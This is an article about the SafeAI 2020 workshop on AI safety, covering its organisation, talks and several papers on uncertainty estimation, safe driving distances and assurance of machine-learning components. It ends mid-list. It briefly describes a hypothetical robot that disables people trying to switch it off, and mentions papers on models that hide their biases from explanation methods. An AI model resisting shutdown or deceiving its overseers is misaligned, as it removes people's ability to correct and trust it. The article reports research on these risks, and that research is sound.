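# SafeAI 2020: the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety in New York

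## How the workshop was organised and what happened on the day

SafeAI 2020 was a one-day workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), held in New York on 7 February 2020 during AAAI-20, that year's research conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It was the second workshop in its series, after one in Honolulu in January 2019. Its proceedings contain 24 papers, on subjects including the perception errors of self-driving cars, face recognition, fake news and debates between AI systems.

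Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and a large conference usually sets aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on one subject. Each workshop has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers, and authors often bring work that is unfinished or falls between established fields. Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, count twenty-three workshops at AAAI-20, on subjects as different as team sports, cyber security and health. SafeAI published its papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series of computer science workshop proceedings in which authors keep their copyright.

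### Two communities and eight organisers

In 2020 two separate research communities used the words "AI safety" for their work. Francis Rhys Ward, who had moved from one towards the other, described both in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (August 2020). One community, safety engineers, has long experience with aircraft and other complex machines. They set safety requirements and gather evidence, through tests, analysis and expert judgement, that a system meets them. The other community is much younger and is concerned with AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Its central problem is how to give a machine the goals people intend it to have. Ward's example, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee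 once it is off. Ward thought that safety engineers would gain from knowing these problems, and that their methods might help to solve them.

The division looks less sharp in some later work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) groups the terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers into four clusters, and treats these as a strong reason to regard the field as a natural extension of older technological safety. Reviewing only peer-reviewed papers probably favours that conclusion, because much of the writing on long-term risk has appeared in reports and online essays.

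SafeAI's organisers wanted both communities in one room, along with AI researchers who belonged to neither. The workshop had eight co-chairs, and they also edited the papers, which Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) published as *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*:

- Huáscar Espinoza, CEA LIST, a research institute of the French atomic energy commission
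- José Hernández-Orallo, Universitat Politècnica de València
- Xin Cynthia Chen, University of Hong Kong
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, University of Cambridge
- Xiaowei Huang, University of Liverpool
- Mauricio Castillo-Effen, Lockheed Martin, the American defence company
- Richard Mallah, Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology
- John McDermid, University of York

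Chen, Mallah and McDermid were new organisers. The other five had edited the first edition's papers, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019). McDermid strengthened the team's engineering expertise, and Mallah brought experience of mapping the field at an organisation concerned with long-term risk.

The reviewers' backgrounds were as varied as the chairs'. SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* lists 47 members of the programme committee, including Russell and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, both known for work on the long-term problem. The list also includes Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and people from Renault, NVIDIA, the car-parts maker DENSO and an Airbus subsidiary.

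### The call, the review and the acceptance figures

SafeAI put eight questions to possible contributors:

1. How far do existing approaches go in making AI and machine learning safe, and where are the gaps?
2. How can engineers build AI software architectures that deserve trust?
3. How can AI-based systems become more ethically aligned?
4. What does safety engineering have to consider for safe interaction between people and machines?
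5. What experience does industry have to offer?
6. How can one characterise or evaluate AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
7. How can the field develop solid technical visions and new paradigms?
8. How do measures of capability and generality, and their trade-offs with performance, affect safety?

Most of these questions would suit a meeting of safety engineers, but the eighth would not. The list of topics under the questions deliberately combines safety standards and certification with reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, and corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

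SafeAI invited four kinds of submission: full technical papers of six to eight pages; proposals for technical talks, which needed only a one-page abstract; position papers of two to four pages on general topics; and position papers of the same length for the AI Safety Landscape, the organisers' project for a shared map of the field. The deadline was 20 November 2019. Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. The review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who had written a paper but authors did not know who had reviewed it. Authors could remove their names if they preferred. The organisers also welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected, along with their earlier reviews.

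The workshop received forty-five submissions. The organisers accepted thirteen full papers, two talks and fifteen posters, and Bang and colleagues give acceptance rates of 29% for full papers and 67% overall. The 29% is thirteen divided by all forty-five submissions, including any position papers and talk proposals, so the rate for full papers alone was probably higher. A poster could be a substantial paper. According to the page numbers in *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*, an entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp, the poster paper "SafeLife 1.0" has eleven pages, while one of the two papers that won the workshop's award has five.

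### Sessions, discussants and panels

The workshop ran from 8:30 to 17:30 at the Hilton New York Midtown. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that, with so many perspectives present, anyone could find grounds to criticise any paper harshly, because it had probably missed some important issue. They asked for constructive discussion and said the AI safety community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful.

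Each of the five sessions at SafeAI began with talks by the authors, followed by a debate panel. A discussant who was not one of the authors commented on the papers, and the panel then turned to the issues they had in common. Each session's length came to twenty minutes per paper, including the panel, so the talks had to be brief. The discussants were people already connected with the workshop. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on long-term risk at Cambridge, was to discuss the papers on fairness, and Mallah those on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Poster presenters had two minutes each to introduce their work, and then stood by their posters during the coffee breaks and lunch.

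| Session | Talks on the programme | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial Machine Learning | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Assurance Cases for AI-based Systems | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Considerations for the AI Safety Landscape | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Fairness and Bias | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Uncertainty and Safe AI | 4 | 3 |
| Posters | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 29 | 24 |

The organisers' summary of the day is not always reliable on these sessions. Bang and colleagues write in the workshop report that session 1 included a bio-inspired way "to deal with adversarial attacks", which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The paper, "Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks", is about an attack, not a defence.

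### Why the programme and the proceedings differ

SafeAI accepted thirty items, of which twenty-nine appeared on the programme and twenty-four in the proceedings. One evidently dropped out before the programme was final. Two rules in the call could explain the other five. Technical talks did not need a paper, and authors could keep an accepted paper out of the proceedings. They might do so because CEUR-WS does not remove papers after publication, and some conferences and journals refuse work that has already appeared in a permanent collection.

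A comparison of the programme with the contents in dblp shows which five are missing. Two were session talks: "Nothing to See Here", by Dylan Slack and colleagues, on ways to hide a model's biases from the methods that are supposed to explain its decisions, and "A Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach for Robust Deep Learning", by Yasaman Esfandiari and colleagues. The other three were posters:

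- "How do I fool you?", by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, on misleading explanations (the programme has it as "not presented")
- "Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods", as the title begins, by Meet Vadera and colleagues, on classifiers built from Bayesian neural networks, which treat their own weights as uncertain
- "The Incentives that Shape Behavior", by Ryan Carey and colleagues

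A sixth paper, on models that conceal unfairness, seems to be missing from the proceedings because Botty Dimanov and colleagues changed its title, which now begins "You Shouldn't Trust Me". Even with that paper included, readers who see only the proceedings will still underestimate how much of the programme concerned deceptive explanations.

### What the invited speakers planned to argue

SafeAI published abstracts for one keynote and two invited talks. The abstracts describe what each speaker planned to argue, and the talks may have differed.

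Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research gave the keynote, on the blind spots of AI in the open world. In her abstract, Kamar writes that models fail on some kinds of cases because their training did not cover them, and that these blind spots occur in different machine learning frameworks. She proposed combining algorithms with human feedback, so that people help find the errors a system cannot find by itself and developers use those findings to debug it.

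François Terrier, of the French atomic energy commission, called current certification practices "antiquated" and unable to keep up with a stream of corrections and updates. An assessor who certifies a safety-critical system normally approves a particular version of it. If small changes to the system have small effects, the assessor can concentrate on what has changed. Terrier objected that a small change, for instance in the data or the setting of use, can have a disproportionate effect on the quality of an AI component. He wanted an evolutionary approach, in which a system's qualification proceeds along with the system. The abstract offers considerations towards such an approach but describes the certification of systems with AI components as still a "grand challenge".

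Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, criticised the usual way of testing language systems, in which researchers train a model on part of a dataset and measure its accuracy on the held-out remainder. The same people, following the same instructions, have usually labelled both parts, so both contain the same accidental patterns. For example, if the answers to questions about short texts are nearly always in the first sentence, a model that has learned only to look there will do well on the held-out questions without understanding the texts. Singh argued that held-out accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model generalises and an even worse measure of its resistance to attack. He planned to present two automated ways of exposing such shortcuts. Semantic adversaries reword an input without changing its meaning until the model changes its answer. Universal triggers are short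 strings of words that push a model towards a wrong output whatever text they accompany. He also planned to describe new benchmarks that test comprehension directly.

### The AI Safety Landscape

On 6 February, the day before the workshop, the organisers held a meeting about the AI Safety Landscape project at Bloomberg's offices. The project had begun in August 2019 at SafeAI's sister workshop at the IJCAI conference, AISafety, which devoted its whole second day to it, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*. Its premise was that people working on AI safety lacked a common vocabulary. *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides on the project by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, proposed seeking agreement on terms, on existing theory and technical solutions, and on the gaps between them, and perhaps turning the result into a formal body of knowledge.

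The New York meeting was the second, and participants were still deciding what to make. They leaned towards an interactive online tool with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and lay people, but were not sure whether it should be a wiki. The draft list of categories drew many comments: that policy and governance were missing, that ethics perhaps needed its own category, and that the heading "Foundations" covered too much.

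They also debated whether the map should include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The argument for including it was that some problems of AGI already have counterparts in present systems. The slides mention explainability and value alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals that people intend. The argument against was that AGI was hypothetical and some of its problems would not arise until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for that part of the map in the near term. The choice depends on whom the map is for. The slides record no decision, but the workshop had in effect made one by including the safety of AGI among the topics in its call for papers.

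Espinoza and colleagues left the meeting with offers of work from people at more than a dozen organisations and a plan to release a specification document within a couple of months. On the day of the workshop they gave a ten-minute progress report. The next AISafety workshop had a session on the Landscape, though in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*, Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020) give its date as January 2021, half a year after they published the papers. By February 2021 the project had become an organisation, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) used the closing slides of *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* to invite participants to join.

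Not much seems to have come of the consortium. A directory entry from October 2021, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)*, describes it as active and its purpose as creating a consensus-based, interactive knowledge base on the subfields of AI safety, their terms, research gaps and people. The biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah* page lists him as executive director "in 2021" and mentions no later role in the consortium. As of December 2026, there is no sign that the consortium has published the knowledge base or produced anything else.

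In 2026 the closest thing to such a map in wide use is the AI Risk Repository at MIT, a set of open datasets and shared taxonomies. The project lists the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports among the works that cite it. It is separate from the Landscape and narrower in scope. It organises risks, mitigations and incidents, while the Landscape was also meant to cover the field's theory, methods and vocabulary.

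### The best paper award

The programme committee nominated five papers for the best paper award, and workshop participants voted on them online. SafeAI announced two winners without giving vote counts or naming the other three candidates. One winner, "Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics", by Maximilian Henne, Adrian Schwaiger, Karsten Roscher and Gereon Weiss, compares methods for estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The other, "PURSS", by Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues, is about safe driving rules for automated cars whose perception is uncertain.

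Weiss and Salay both sat on the committee that drew up the shortlist. This is common at small workshops, but it may have helped their papers because they knew the other judges. The timing may also have helped, since the two papers were the last talks of the day and the voters had just heard them when the organisers presented the award at the close.

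## Uncertainty and robustness, with the two award-winning papers

A neural network that classifies images produces a label and a score for that label, and the score can be high even when the label is wrong. The score usually comes from softmax, a function that turns the network's final outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. It looks like a probability, but it is often too high. For example, a car's network might give the label "traffic sign" a score of 0.97 for an image of a pedestrian. If the score were low, the car could slow down or switch to a simpler, better-tested system, but a high score doesn't trigger either response.

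Uncertainty estimation methods aim to produce more reliable confidence scores. Engineers often want these scores to be calibrated, meaning they match the model's success rate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives the example of a detector that reports pedestrians with 80% to 90% confidence. If only 70% of those cases contain a pedestrian, the detector is overconfident. Calibration is a property of averages, so a detector that is right 70% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores are useless for deciding which outputs to distrust.

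### Choosing when to distrust a network

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, one of the workshop's two prize papers, asked which scores are best for triggering a fallback. They compared five methods:

- **Softmax** served as the baseline.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through the network many times, each time with random parts switched off, and averages the results.
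- **Deep Ensembles** trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their outputs.
- **Learned Confidence** gives the network a second output, a number *c* between 0 and 1, and trains it to be low where the network tends to fail.
- **Evidential Deep Learning** makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class, from which a measure of overall uncertainty follows.

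During training, Learned Confidence replaces the network's prediction *p* with a mixture, *cp* + (1 − *c*)*y*, where *y* is the correct answer. A lower *c* gives the correct answer more weight, which reduces the penalty for a wrong classification. But training also adds a penalty of −λ log *c*, which grows as *c* falls. The network therefore minimizes its total penalty by keeping *c* high on the images it can classify and lowering it on the rest.

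The test images came from three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (43 kinds of sign). Henne and colleagues counted a prediction as certain if its score was above a set threshold. Their *remaining error rate* is the share of all images with predictions that are certain but wrong, and their *remaining accuracy rate* is the share with predictions that are certain and correct. A safe system needs a low remaining error rate. It also needs a high remaining accuracy rate, because otherwise it would be in fallback mode much of the time.

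In their CIFAR-10 results, a system with the threshold at zero acts on every prediction and gets almost 120 out of 1,000 images wrong. A higher threshold can cut the remaining error rate to 2%, if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% is acceptable. The system then acts on 770 of the 1,000 predictions, of which 20 are wrong, and sends the other 230 images to the fallback, including about 130 that it had labelled correctly. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the fallback, since asking for a second look does little harm but an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous in itself.

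Deep Ensembles gave the best combination of the two rates on all three datasets. On MNIST it cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of accuracy, though the differences there often amount to a few images. Learned Confidence was a strong second on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, Learned Confidence was close to Monte Carlo dropout and softmax, but the softmax curve stopped earlier, so no threshold could reduce softmax's remaining error to the level the other methods reached. Evidential Deep Learning did so poorly on the signs that Henne and colleagues left it out of that comparison.

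The ranking should be read with some care because the methods did not all use the same network. Learned Confidence's results come from VGG16, a deep network, because it worked considerably better there, while most of the others come from a small network with six layers. Softmax, by contrast, was much more overconfident on VGG16. Learned Confidence also takes less computation, which is attractive for a computer in a car. It needs one run per image, while Deep Ensembles needed seven networks and Monte Carlo dropout needed a hundred runs.

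Learned Confidence was also badly calibrated, giving low scores to many correct answers, but it still came second on CIFAR-10. This is possible because, if an engineer sets the threshold by looking at data, it does not matter whether correct answers score 0.9 or 0.4, as long as wrong answers score lower.

### PURSS: safe distances when perception is uncertain

The method in the other award-winning paper depends on calibration because it uses the reported probabilities in the driving rules. These rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances an automated car must keep and how it must react to avoid causing a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. They formalised five common-sense rules, beginning with "do not hit someone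 from behind".

For that rule they assume a bad but reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up during its response time and only then brakes, no harder than it must. The smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking it will then apply and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

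Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 m during the response time, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 43.2 m. If the front car is actually driving at 18 m/s, it stops in 20.3 m and the safe distance is 47.9 m. A rear car that overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s will therefore follow almost 5 m too closely, even though it applies the formula correctly.

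Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handled sensing errors in a separate part of their model, with redundant sensors as one safeguard. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *PURSS*, proposed bringing the uncertainty into the rules. The method has four steps:

1. The perception software builds a world model, a list of the surrounding road users with their types, positions and speeds. For any world model, RSS gives a set of safe actions.
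2. A perception error is a safety risk if it makes an action look safe that is not safe in the real situation. Errors that leave the set of safe actions unchanged do not matter for safety.
3. The engineers choose a confidence level, and the software reports a set of world models that contains the true one with that probability. A speed becomes a range, and a type becomes a list of possible types or a broader class, such as "something is blocking the lane".
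4. The car may take only actions that are safe in every world model in the set.

If the set contains the truth with a probability of 95%, the permitted actions are safe with a probability of at least 95%. In the example above, suppose the car measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. At a confidence level of 68%, the range is 19 to 21 m/s, and the car must allow for a speed of 19 m/s, which gives a distance of 45.6 m. At 95%, it must allow for 18 m/s, and the distance rises to 47.9 m.

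The definition in step 2 has a gap. It appears to count a phantom pedestrian as harmless, since a car is also allowed to brake on an empty road. But Hoss and colleagues explain that the original RSS paper treats such phantoms as safety-critical, because they can cause needless and dangerous braking.

PURSS is a position paper. It left the trade-off between caution and progress to future work and did not settle whether perception software can supply probabilities good enough for the method. Czarnecki's slides on the same approach, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give an example of the accuracy the rules would require. When the software decides whether something is blocking the lane, its probability of error could be at most one in a billion. One in ten thousand would be enough for telling a moving vehicle from a fixed obstacle, because a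 car that cannot tell can treat the object as fixed and stop.

Showing that software meets the first figure would be very hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a failure has probability *p* (below 0.1), then 1/*p* independent trials will contain no failure with a probability of at least 14%. Even a billion flawless trials would be weak evidence that the software meets the figure. Czarnecki said that nobody could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and that its role was to anticipate risks further ahead. He also noted that RSS already makes cars drive more cautiously than people do, for instance when merging, and PURSS can only make them more cautious.

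*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) shares an author with PURSS, Jack Weast of Intel, but deliberately avoids feeding statistical distributions through the RSS equations. Instead, it divides driving conditions into narrow sets and assesses the probability that the car has picked the right one. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) stayed closer to PURSS in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*. They limited the probability that the true safety margin is larger than the one the car keeps, and tried the method in simulated highway merging. This partly provides the missing test, though the realism of the perception errors depends on how the simulator was designed.

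### A network that errs on the safe side

Some systems can do without confidence scores because errors in one direction are safe. Aircraft makers have detailed physical models of a plane's braking distance after landing. These models are too demanding for the onboard computers, but a small neural network can imitate them. If the network overestimates the braking distance, the crew gets a cautious figure, whereas an underestimate could lead to the plane running off the end of the runway.

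Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, showed how to make underestimates rare and how to prove it. They add a fixed amount *t*, the shift, to everything the network outputs. Then they compare the shifted network *g* + *t* with the physical model *f* on a fresh sample of inputs, called the calibration sample, and count the underestimates. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, links that count to the unknown true rate:

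$$P\big(g(X)+t<f(X)\big) \le \text{observed share of underestimates} + \text{a small remainder}$$

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration sample, and the remainder shrinks as the sample grows. The choice of the shift *t* is the difficult part, because an engineer will naturally choose the smallest shift that removes every underestimate in the sample, but an ordinary bound covers only a shift fixed in advance. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore proved a version that holds for all shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

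*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results for a calibration sample of 181,000 inputs. Before the shift, the networks underestimated the distance more than half the time. After it, the rate was guaranteed to be at most 4 in 10,000, with δ at one in a billion. A simple calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If the shift is fixed in advance, a network with a true failure rate ε passes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 181,000 trials, that probability falls to one in a billion when ε is about 1.1 in 10,000. The published bound is looser, as expected if it has to cover every shift.

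The tradeoff is lower accuracy. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94 even with a training method designed to keep the later shift small, and to 112 and 142 with two other training methods.

The proof holds for any network and physical model, but only if the calibration inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, which is a strong condition. Ducoffe points out that certification authorities want engineers to cover more than the real operating conditions. If real landings made up only a thousandth of the range from which the engineers drew their sample, an overall failure rate of 4 in 10,000 would be compatible with a failure rate of 40% on real landings. Anyone who uses the bound in an assurance case therefore has to justify the choice of inputs as well as the mathematics.

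*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021), a follow-up at SafeAI 2021, replaced the probabilistic guarantee with a certain one. It assumes that the physical model is monotonic; for example, a higher speed always means a longer braking distance. If the network's output also rises with speed, and its output at 60 m/s is at least the true distance at 61 m/s, then it cannot underestimate at any speed in between. Enough such points give a guarantee over the whole domain. This method loses far more accuracy than the probabilistic one. According to Ducoffe's slides, the guaranteed network had a root-mean-square error of 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network. The probabilistic version is usually more practical, if one can trust the sample.

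### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A model in use will sometimes receive out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from its training data. One proposed way to catch them is to train a generative model, which learns how probable different images are, and reject any image it rates as improbable. However, these models can rate unfamiliar images as *more* probable than the images they learned from. Ryo Kamoi and Kei Kobayashi traced part of the problem to the prior distribution, the model's starting assumption about how its internal codes are spread. Most models assume a single cluster. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models is Sensitive to Prior Distribution Choice* (2019), a companion to their SafeAI poster, shows that assuming several clusters lowers the ratings of unfamiliar images for two standard pairs of datasets, one of which pairs clothing with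 handwritten digits. They found the method difficult to apply to complex datasets, even with prior knowledge of the data, so it is more useful for explaining why the probability ratings fail than for detecting unfamiliar inputs in a car.

Developers can also retrain a model when conditions change, but training on new data can erase what the model learned before. This is a safety problem because results from tests run before the update may no longer apply. Ashish Gaurav and colleagues addressed this problem in a poster on continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Two of the poster's six authors, Krzysztof Czarnecki and Sean Sedwards, also worked on PURSS.

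Adversarial examples are harder to deal with than accidental changes, because an attacker can look for the model's weak points. The bio-inspired attack in the workshop's first session was by Bowei Xi and colleagues, according to dblp. *Adversarial Image Translation* (2019), by Kazuya Kakizaki and Kosuke Yoshida, covers "unrestricted" adversarial examples for face recognition, in which the changes to an image need not be small. Many defences guarantee only that small changes will not alter the output, and that guarantee does not cover a large change that still leaves a natural-looking face.

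Attacks also limit how useful a benchmark like that of Henne and colleagues is to an engineer. A remaining error rate of 2% applies to ordinary test images, but an attacker will look for the images in that 2%. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) connects uncertainty and robustness by using random samples to give a separate robustness guarantee for each level of confidence. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the input or on how the network learned. Like the braking-distance bound, the guarantee holds only with high probability, so an attacker can still search for exceptions.

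### Do better uncertainty scores make a system safer?

Researchers often cite safety as the reason for studying uncertainty. Aravantinos and Schlicht objected in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers seldom explain how uncertainty scores are supposed to support safety engineering. The objection is fair, and later comparisons strengthen it.

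*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression Models* (2025) compares measures of calibration for models that predict a quantity, such as a distance. The measures often conflict, and some lead to opposite conclusions about the same correction, so a developer could pick whichever one shows an improvement. Better calibration may also fail to improve performance on a task. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data Streams* (2023) uses five methods to detect when incoming data have changed. One method was better calibrated than the others, but the choice of method made little difference to how well the detector worked. Learned Confidence also placed second despite being poorly calibrated. These results suggest that calibration is a poor guide to safety unless the system relies on the actual values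 of the probabilities, as PURSS does.

The guarantees also share a weakness, in that scores are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, where a system most needs them. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) note in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* that methods of this kind assume the same data distribution in calibration and in use. The braking-distance bound depends on the same condition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes in its guide *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the assumptions behind conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs, are unlikely to hold in the real world.

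A good score can still make a system safer if engineers connect it to a decision and test the two together. Recent work has moved in that direction. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the farthest distance at which a car can reliably detect an object, which engineers can compare directly with a braking distance. Lee, Ruchkin and colleagues (2025) build models of a whole system, including perception, that are pessimistic with high probability, so engineers can verify the system's behaviour as well as its scores.

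The recent work most similar to PURSS is a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions before a machine carries them out. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate from labelled data how often perception goes wrong and put confidence intervals around those estimates. Their shield blocks any action that could be unsafe for error rates within those intervals. Unlike PURSS, it does not rely on the network's own uncertainty estimates. However, engineers must know how the system moves and describe it with a finite list of states and actions, which is much easier for a small test problem than for a city street.

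## Safety engineering and verification of learned components

A car can use a good confidence score to determine when to slow down, but the score does not show that the car is safe enough to sell. Safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe in four steps. First, they look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Second, they derive requirements from the hazards, for the whole car and then for its parts. For example, the lane-keeping software might have to report the distance to the lane boundary to within a few centimetres. Third, they gather evidence that each part meets its requirements. Finally, they set out the reasoning in an assurance case so that someone else can check it.

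With a machine-learning component, the chain breaks at the requirements. A programmer can write down when a car must brake for a pedestrian, but not which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) adopts an argument from Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who also co-wrote PURSS, that people often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task, and might not need it if they could. Engineers also cannot tell from a network's weights why it produces a given output, so inspecting the component does not make up for the missing specification. The braking-distance network was an exception because the physical model it imitated gave the right answer for every input.

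In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The two papers in the workshop's session on assurance cases each proposed such a method.

### How a correct output can cause a hazard

Engineers have long examined components with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through the parts one at a time, asking how each could fail and what would happen next. Smith and colleagues thought this too narrow for learned components, which can cause harm without failing. They define a hazard contribution mode as a way in which a component's output can help to bring the wider system into a hazardous state. There are four modes, depending on whether the output is accurate and whether it is the kind of performance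 that engineers expected after validating the model:

- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping component measures the distance to a lane marking correctly, but a road crew has removed that marking and its traces are still visible.
- **Expected with error.** The road is normal, but errors in the sensors and in the processing of the image make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone has learned by trial and error that banking left avoids collisions. It does so when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, although the rules of the air require both to bank right.
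- **Unexpected with error.** A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

The lane-keeping examples show how a component's error can become a hazard. Suppose the car is 25 cm from the lane boundary and the steering controller corrects course when the estimated distance is below 30 cm. If the component estimates 40 cm, the controller does nothing and the car may drift over the line, even though the controller is working as designed. If the component estimates 10 cm, the controller makes a correction, which was needed anyway. Both estimates are wrong by 15 cm, but only the first is dangerous. A requirement that allowed errors of up to 20 cm would permit the dangerous estimate, so engineers have to derive the component's safety threshold from what the whole car can tolerate.

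The removed marking is a harder case because checking the component's accuracy will not reveal the problem. For known hazards, Smith and colleagues recommend prevention by including such roads in the training and test data and penalising the conditions that lead to the hazard during training. For unexpected outputs, they rely more on the surrounding system, with monitors that catch dangerous outputs and a second component of a different design. They also give a template for arguing that engineers have dealt with the expected and accurate mode. Part of the template assumes that the system can detect when an output crosses its safety threshold. This is a strong assumption here, because the distance to an old marking looks like any other distance, and the car would need a map or another sensor to detect the problem.

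In the drone example, "accurate" means only that the action earns the most reward. Researchers who worry about more powerful AI would call this a badly specified goal, so this engineering paper raises one of their central problems.

Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking and do not claim that the list is complete. They did not apply it to a real product, and they left out hazards that arise from interactions between several components. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving lorry developer Torc, instead adapts failure analysis to the stages of building a model. It lists what can go wrong at each stage, with remedies, in a template that teams can fill in. This is easier to make routine, but a team that follows every stage correctly could still build a component that measures the wrong marking.

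### An assurance argument with blanks to fill in

An assurance argument pattern is a reusable template for part of an assurance case. It lays out the claims, how they support one another and the kind of evidence each needs, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues give such a pattern for a learned model in the session's other paper, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*.

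Its top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. The claim concerns safety requirements rather than general performance because a model with excellent average accuracy can still fail in the few situations that matter for safety. It supports a larger argument about the whole system, which also has to cover how engineers integrate the model, monitor it in use and manage its updates.

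Below the top claim, the pattern requires a separate argument for trusting each item the claim depends on: the description of the operating environment, the requirements, the data, the model and the verification results. Picardi and colleagues call these confidence arguments. Each specifies the properties the item should have, such as completeness for a dataset, and the activities and evidence that show it has them.

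Moving down the pattern, the **requirements** must preserve the intent of the system's safety requirements, cover all of them and be unambiguous. The **data** should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The **model** should perform well, withstand disturbances and be open to interpretation. **Verification** should be comprehensive, relevant to the context and comprehensible to safety experts who do not specialise in machine learning. The paper illustrates the last three stages with examples from medicine and driving:

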